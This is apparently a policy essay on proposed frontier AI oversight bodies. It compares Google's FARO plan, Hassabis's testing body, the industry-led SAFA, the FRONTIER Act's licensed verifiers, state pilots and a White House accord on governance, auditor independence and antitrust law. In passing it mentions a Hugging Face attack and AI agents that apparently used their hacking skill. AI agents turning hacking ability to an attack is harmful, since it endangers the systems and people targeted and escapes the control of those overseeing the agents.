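Google's June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body funded by industry and supervised by a federal agency. Google names NERC and FINRA as models for it. Any company that had built a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model would be any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. NIST or FARO would then replace that threshold with a test of whether a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

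FARO would eventually adopt safety standards, and outside auditors would check models against them. Until then, each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed that framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it.

Google would also limit auditors to standard sets of documents, such as model cards. METR's investigators would have learned very little about the Hugging Face attack from a model card. The developer could respond to the findings and plan its fixes before the auditor finalized the report, which would then go to FARO in confidence. Google has a fair reason for confidentiality, since a leaked report could help a hacker or a competitor, but the public would not see the audit reports.

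In July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would test models itself, together with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones without the developers' help. Industry would provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

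Hassabis's plan is stronger than Google's in that a developer could not shop for a lenient tester. But one body would largely control writing the tests, running them and deciding whether a model can be sold. A test result that can delay a product worth billions will attract at least as much pressure as a hospital's accreditation does. "Up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, so a developer could submit a model three days before release and still comply.

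The heads of the three leading American developers want fairly similar testing bodies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and all propose bodies that could limit access to the most dangerous ones. They have said much less about who would sit on these bodies' boards.

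### From a Treasury plan to a body with no overseer

The Trump administration took up the same idea that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, Claims Journal reported. The government had just used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily disable two models and had pressed OpenAI to change a model before releasing it. Both companies thought these actions were excessive. The plan would give them more predictable treatment and give Wall Street, which feared AI-assisted hacking, a role in setting the standards.

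Almost everything else about the plan was unclear, including who would pay, what the tests would cover and what the SEC would do. Even the overseer may have changed, because by September Gadinis was describing a Treasury plan for a body that reports to a Treasury official. According to Fortune (2026), one reason to choose the SEC was that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them, but Congress gave FERC similar authority over NERC. Neither agency's authority covers AI models, so a testing body with binding powers would need a new law whichever agency oversaw it.

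Over the summer the administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers. The order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's later reporting. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

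The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the body with the other two companies. Nine days later the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

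SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, explain how developers should keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources to do the testing, but they had not worked out how the two bodies would divide the work. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies had not specified any enforcement powers.

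The working group had discussed well-known people for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. A famous chair would help SAFA's reputation, but who could dismiss the chair matters more. Two candidates for scientific adviser also show how hard it is to find independent experts in such a small field. Beth Barnes runs METR, which may well apply to SAFA for accreditation, and Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject extremely well but would have to give up conflicting roles before taking the job.

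The best argument for SAFA is speed, because three companies can start work without waiting for Congress. Voluntary adoption can also make a compulsory standard easier to introduce, as it did for FASB when 750 companies expensed their stock options before they had to. NERC's history is less encouraging, since its rules stayed voluntary until after the 2003 blackout. Without an overseer, nobody could order SAFA to write a standard that its founders didn't want.

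### Licensed verifiers in Congress and the states

The most detailed plan is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which sorts developers into tiers, each adding duties to the one before. Its money thresholds cover a three-year period.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
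| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, which would have to show their independence from the AI industry. A developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would prevent the developer from bargaining over a draft first, as Google's plan would allow. The developer would then have 14 days to explain its fixes, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether they were good enough.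 Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

If a verifier found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The constitutional cases favor a similar division of labor, in which private experts report and an official decides.

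The bill also gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. But it could lose little else, because the bill shields verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe.

The developer would still choose its verifier. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result for the separate annual audit but not for verifiers, though it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest. Extending the ban to verifiers would help only a little, because a developer could pay a strict verifier in full and hire a different one the next year.

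The standard that verifiers would apply is a less obvious problem. The bill defines protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a private firm could be left to judge whether faster drug discovery is worth a one-in-10,000 chance of a deadly epidemic. The Under Secretary could narrow this discretion by writing specific minimum requirements, and should do so because the public has a better claim than a company's contractor to make that choice.

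The bill has sponsors from both parties, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the auditing and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, and it went to two House committees. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

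States have tried weaker versions. Connecticut's pilot, which AI Frontiers calls the furthest advanced, lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. If all six frontier developers took part and were spread evenly across five verifiers, four of the verifiers would have only one client each. California's SB 813 would have offered developers more by shielding them from liability if they met standards set by a private organization that the state attorney general had accredited. It failed this session, though supporters may well bring it back. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

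The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, including third-party audits. Connecticut's pilot might survive, since it seems to offer developers a benefit without requiring anything of them. But a state could not make verification compulsory, even if the federal verifiers turned out to be lax.

### Six companies and a New Year's deadline

In September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a nonbinding accord with the White House. An administration task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and on December 3 it agreed dates with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

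- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors are thus due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. Each company will choose its own auditor and write its own standards. This is weaker than even the old system in Gujarat, where the state at least set the pollution limits.

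The accord does have two advantages over the rest. Meta and Nvidia signed it even though their chief executives had opposed a new regulator, and it has a deadline that outsiders can check. It could also complement SAFA, which plans to supply common standards and accredited auditors but cannot make anyone use them.

### The eight answers side by side

In the table, "open" marks a point that a plan leaves undecided or that reports of it do not settle.

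| Plan | 1. Separate jobs | 2. Independent majority | 3. Protected seats | 4. Compulsory, shared funding | 5. Developer does not pick tester | 6. No member veto | 7. Bounded overseer | 8. Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Partly | Open | Open | Open | No | Open | Partly | Open |
| Hassabis's body | No | Open | Open | Open | Yes | Open | Partly | Open |
| Treasury plan and draft order | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
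| SAFA | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | No | Open |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Connecticut's pilot | Open | Open | Open | No | No | Open | Partly | Open |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | Partly | Open | Open | No | No | Open | Partly | Open |
| White House accord | No | No body | No body | No | No | No | No | Open |

Only three of the 64 answers are a plain "yes", and 36 are open. The FRONTIER Act does best partly because writing a law forces people to settle details that an essay can skip. An open answer could still become a good one if, for example, SAFA adopted a charter with nine independent directors and three from industry.

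The FRONTIER Act's funding counts as "partly" because the largest developers must hire a verifier but each pays only its own. Its outside checks are also partial. The Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment to see whether someone else reached the same findings, and GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But the bill does not require a random sample of repeat assessments, so an Under Secretary who did not want to know the results could choose never to order one.

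None of these plans settles how a board member could lose a seat. That gap matters most for the single bodies. If SAFA's founders could dismiss its chief executive after one harsh report, its other safeguards would hardly matter.

### Who oversees and who picks the tester

Behind these plans are four positions, each with a serious case.

| Position | Who oversees | Who picks the tester | Who is covered |
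|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised self-regulation (Thomas) | A supervisor in the Commerce Department, built from CAISI | Nobody, since the body's own staff test | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with separate rules for foreign and open-weight models |
| Independent standards board with auditors (Gadinis) | In the accounting model, regulators with a veto over appointments | Open | Frontier developers |
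| Licensed verifiers (Fathom) | The government that grants the licenses | Usually the developer | Companies that opt in |
| Several specialized bodies (Cato) | An existing agency for each kind of danger | Open | Models above a threshold that CAISI sets |

Congress could in theory let a government agency pay engineers $1 million, collect fees from industry and skip the slower rulemaking procedures. Thomas's best argument is that it has never let a direct regulator do all three, but has repeatedly let private bodies do so. Thomas also expects developers to want their rivals examined, because each rule burdens some companies more than others and somebody will usually benefit from enforcing it. That seems right for a rule that burdens one developer, but much less so for one that delays every developer's next model.

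Gadinis would build on the safety procedures AI companies already have. Every major developer publishes a safety framework, and Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But the companies can't provide outside confirmation that they followed their own procedures, so he would add a written standard and a corps of auditors to check compliance with it.

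Gadinis finds a way to limit the overseer in international accounting. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the international accounting board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require that board's standards. An AI board set up this way might be accepted abroad where an American one would not be. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards.

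Securities regulators enforce accounting boards' standards, but no American authority currently has a general power to reject an AI model that ignores a standard. Gadinis's board would need a law, large customers or insurers to enforce its standards, and a veto over appointments would not provide that enforcement.

Fathom argues that government is too slow to keep up with AI and that nobody should trust companies to grade their own work. Licensing several verifiers also lets a government close a bad one and keep the others running, whereas FERC has no alternative to NERC. Fathom takes no corporate donations, so it has less of a stake than most in who wins. But the evidence on garages and credit ratings is a strong reason not to let developers choose their verifiers, and Fathom's plan would be much stronger if the licensing authority assigned them.

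The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, doubts that anyone can copy FINRA. When Congress set up securities self-regulation in 1934, it let the exchanges lead. The government would keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door," as a chairman of the SEC later put it. By 1975 Congress had given the SEC far more control over the exchanges' rules and discipline. Cato similarly expects courts and voters to demand closer supervision of a private AI body that can keep a product off the market, and it expects that supervision to bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

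Cato proposes several narrower bodies instead. One for hacking would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biology to the health department. Unlike the SEC, these overseers already know the subjects. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set minimum tests. Only government could punish a developer or block a model's release.

Cato's approach would work less well for loss of control, which doesn't clearly fall under any one government agency. A body that tested hacking ability might have measured the Hugging Face agents' skill correctly without investigating why they used it. Cato leaves questions that cross several fields to CAISI, whose small budget would have to cover a lot of work.

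Cato and Thomas partly agree about government oversight. Cato concedes that some of the SEC's growing control was justified, and Thomas would start with a strong supervisor rather than add one after a scandal. Both would also have government handle the most severe penalties. They disagree mainly over whether one private body should write the rules, run the tests and discipline its members for lesser violations.

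The Council on Foreign Relations would restrict industry funding more than any of the four. It would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for the work of the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. That would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but Congress or philanthropists would then have to fund the standards every year, and neither is a dependable source.

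### Large developers writing rules for their rivals

One difficulty with all of these plans is that a few large companies know the most about frontier AI, so they will shape the rules, many of which will also bind smaller, foreign and open-weight competitors.

Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to cut off a user who misuses its model. OpenAI could comply easily, because its models run on computers it controls. A developer that publishes its model's weights could not, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The rule would have a real safety purpose, but it would also shut out competitors that publish their weights. An outsider could not tell from the text of the rule whether SAFA had adopted it for safety or to exclude those competitors.

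Cost can have the same effect unintentionally. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on them, and a startup with $100 million would spend 20%. 李 reports worries that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers. Meta and many of those developers were not expected to face evaluation in SAFA's first round, but if their models proved capable enough, they could later have to follow standards that three of their competitors had started writing without them.

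Exempting small companies creates the opposite problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that spent $900 million on AI over three years would be exempt from both the annual audit and the verifier, no matter how dangerous its model was. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made powerful models much cheaper to train. In July the Chinese startup Moonshot released a model that rivaled more expensive American systems, according to Claims Journal.

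The plans deal with outsiders differently. Hassabis would apply the same thresholds to every model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights are open, and would put open-source representatives on the board. Google hopes that countries will eventually accept one another's approvals. Thomas has thought about this the most. He would make every company with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations a member, including startups, to give them a say. The supervisor would set the threshold, because established members would be tempted to set it in their own favor.

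Thomas would give foreign developers no votes or board seats. He argues that they could not get the security clearances some tests require, and that foreign companies already list on American stock exchanges under rules they did not help write. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the body had certified it. The supervisor would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. A business using one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

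That would probably work for a bank or a hospital, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. It would do little about a criminal who downloads the same model. Thomas more or less accepts this when he says regulation will reach companies better than individuals. The registry's strongest feature is public funding for the tests, which removes the cost barrier for small and open developers.

Part of the remedy is to write rules about results. The cutoff rule could instead require a developer to show that its model gives no serious help with a biological weapon, even after someone has removed its safeguards. Both closed and open-weight developers would then at least have a way to comply. A closed developer might struggle to show this and ask to rely on monitoring its users, while an open-weight developer could try to meet the rule by removing dangerous material from the training data.

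The overseer should also look at competition for itself, as FERC does with NERC's standards. SAFA would have no supervisor to do this.

A broader complaint concerns the public more than rival companies. Tech Policy Press argues that Google's proposal helps define what counts as an AI problem, because it gives frontier dangers a special regulator and leaves most other AI harms to existing law. A testing body can treat every developer fairly and still test only for the dangers that interest developers.

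### Whether antitrust law allows it

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a standards body run by competitors always risks becoming such an agreement. Courts usually allow these bodies because common standards can help buyers, but not when members use them to shut out a rival.

In 1980 a fire-safety association was considering whether its model electrical code should allow plastic pipe, a new competitor to steel pipe for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield the largest of these makers from the antitrust suit that followed, even though many state and local governments adopted the code as law. A jury had awarded the plastic pipe maker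 $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. In an earlier case, the Court had held a nonprofit engineering society itself liable after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used its boiler code against another.

A developer that SAFA's standards shut out could bring a similar case. The White House asked the founders to agree on standards, but that request would not protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected the same kind of defense from oil companies, which had argued that officials knew about their scheme to prop up prices and went along with it.

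Formal supervision gives much better protection against antitrust suits. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange keep its fixed brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over them. This is one practical advantage a supervised body has over SAFA, and a reason for the companies themselves to want an overseer.

Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety. Until it does, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It could get an AI body started quickly, but it would also tie the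 body to whoever is president.

The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem because competitors would not need to meet. Each developer would deal with its verifiers separately, and the government would write the minimum requirements.

Hassabis's idea that the body could coordinate a slowdown would be the hardest to defend in court. If three developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, the delay might prevent a disaster, but it would also let each developer keep selling its current model without fear that another would overtake it. An order from a public official would be much safer legally, because a company that obeys the government is not conspiring with its rivals. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work this way, but each would apply to a particular developer's models, so an industry-wide pause would require several orders at once.

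An exemption could cover test methods, incident reports and security flaws, and exclude prices, customers and salaries. Release dates are harder to exclude, because a body that receives every model up to 30 days before release will know when each developer plans to launch. Its staff would have to withhold the testing schedule from the board's industry members.
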